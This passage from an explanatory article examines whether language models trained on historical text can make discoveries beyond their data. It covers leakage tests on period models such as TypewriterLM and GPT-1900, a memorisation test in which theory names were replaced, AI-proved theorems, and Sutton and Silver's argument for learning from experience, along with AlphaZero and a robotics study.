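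The models solved some problems, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. For instance, given a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, one model changed a plus sign to a minus sign to write the function that moves it back. The models did far worse than similar models trained on the web, although they improved slowly with size.

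Nobody who wrote the training text knew Python, so these programs go beyond what the contributors knew. But the models learned the language from the examples in the prompt. With 100 attempts, a one-character change could also be a lucky variation on an example, so it is only weak evidence that the model understood how to reverse the function.

Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising almost 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to their model. Surprise per character rose for events after 1930, especially in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This shows that later events are harder for the model to predict, but other tests would have to show whether it can foresee anything.

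### Problems with testing for discovery

Later knowledge can get into old text through wrong dates, modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their data for anachronisms, but the model could still give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. If it had produced a good idea from the 1940s, they couldn't have been sure that the idea hadn't come from the training data.

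*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests whether later text leaked into the training data of TypewriterLM, a model trained on text from 1700 to 1913, by asking the model about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after 1913 suggest leakage. A low score on those events is evidence against leakage only if the model can recall earlier events, since a model that recalls nothing would also score low.

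Failure is also hard to interpret. Old books and newspapers exist mainly as scans, which software transcribes with many errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on transcriptions made by people. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. If a small model trained on error-filled text doesn't discover relativity, the cause may be its size or the quality of its data, rather than a limit on what anyone can learn from text.

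Further training also makes success harder to interpret. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a recent Anthropic model, to judge answers while training the chat version of their model, so modern preferences influenced that version. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version of GPT-1900, a model based mainly on text from before 1900, that was trained by reinforcement learning to explain observations that contradict the physics of its time, such as radioactive decay. Whoever chose those observations already knew which ones had mattered. The training data for the standard GPT-1900 base model also includes some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a stricter version.

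Another approach uses a modern model but disguises the discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test that gave a 20-billion-parameter model two candidate theories and asked it to pick the one that reinterpreted existing ideas. Three cases came from the history of science and two were invented.

| Case | Original names | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy | 67% | 42% |
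| Relativity | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% |
| All cases | 87% | 48% |

Once the names were removed, the model did no better overall than the 50% expected from guessing. It still recognised relativity, probably because the formula is famous whatever its symbols are called. These results suggest that a model's apparent insight into past discoveries may be mostly memory. But accuracy also fell sharply on the invented cases, which the model couldn't have remembered from history books, so it may have been using the meanings of the names to reason. The test used only one model and 60 trials in each condition, and the model had to recognise a good theory, which is easier than inventing one.

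*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes testing AI systems in artificial worlds with laws invented by their designers. These laws would not appear in any history book, and the designers could check the systems' answers. If systems succeeded there but made no comparable discoveries in real physics, the reason might be that no simple undiscovered laws are within reach.

### Why new proofs don't settle the question

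In 2026, AI models proved mathematical results that no person had proved before, so an AI system can sometimes go beyond the people whose work it learned from. These proofs don't refute the ceiling argument, which is about models trained only to match human responses. Recent models also train on getting mathematics problems right, as the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes.

A model that rarely succeeds at a task can learn to succeed reliably if its answers can be tested for correctness. Suppose a model produces a valid proof of some theorem once in 10,000 attempts. In 50,000 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is over 99%, and a proof checker can identify it even though nobody has seen it before. Training on that proof can then make the model more likely to produce similar ones.

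It is unclear how much of the ability comes from each kind of training. On school mathematics, the later stages mainly made Olmo 3 more reliable at problems its base model could already solve. That may not be true of research mathematics, where the base model's chance of success could be close to zero. Finding out would require testing a model before and after the later stages with the same unsolved problems, number of attempts and proof checker.

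Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for a model to learn something people don't know, because new theorems follow from axioms that people have already written down. A model's proof of a new theorem is therefore little evidence about whether it could learn an unrecorded fact about the world.

### Learning from experience instead

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks that developers rely too much on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver argue that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people have already recorded, so systems will have to learn from the results of their own actions. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and that it gets no feedback from the world when it tells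 a user something false.

The clearest case for his view is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues point out that it used no human data and still came to play better than any person. It needed only the rules of the game and a method for learning from wins and losses.

Critics accept that experience can take a system beyond its teachers, but question whether it can replace human data. AlphaZero could play millions of games with exact rules and a clear winner, and few other tasks are like that. Patel replied to Sutton that imitation gives a model a starting point from which reinforcement learning can succeed. The model needs some early successes because, as in the Olmo 3 mathematics training, it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Even AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's example of a system that learned by proving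 theorems, began with about 100,000 proofs by people before generating about 100 million more.

Sutton often compares good learning systems to animals. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, points out in his post *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that a newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has already prepared its brain. He regards text prediction as a crude substitute for that preparation.

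The two approaches can also work together in robotics. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, asked people to remotely operate robots in tasks such as carrying a plate of small tomatoes without spilling any. The operators succeeded in at most one of ten attempts, so there were almost no successes to imitate. Software then added limits on the robot's movements, such as how far the plate could tilt, and revised them after analyzing each round of failures. With these limits, the operators succeeded 70–90% of the time.

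Robots trained on the resulting data succeeded on their own in 60–70% of attempts, with the same limits in place. They learned better when the data included failed attempts than when it included only successes. The operators couldn't perform the tasks unaided, but they could see when an attempt had failed, such as when a tomato fell. For many other tasks, such as giving legal advice or planning a city, people may not see the result for years, and may disagree about whether it was good.
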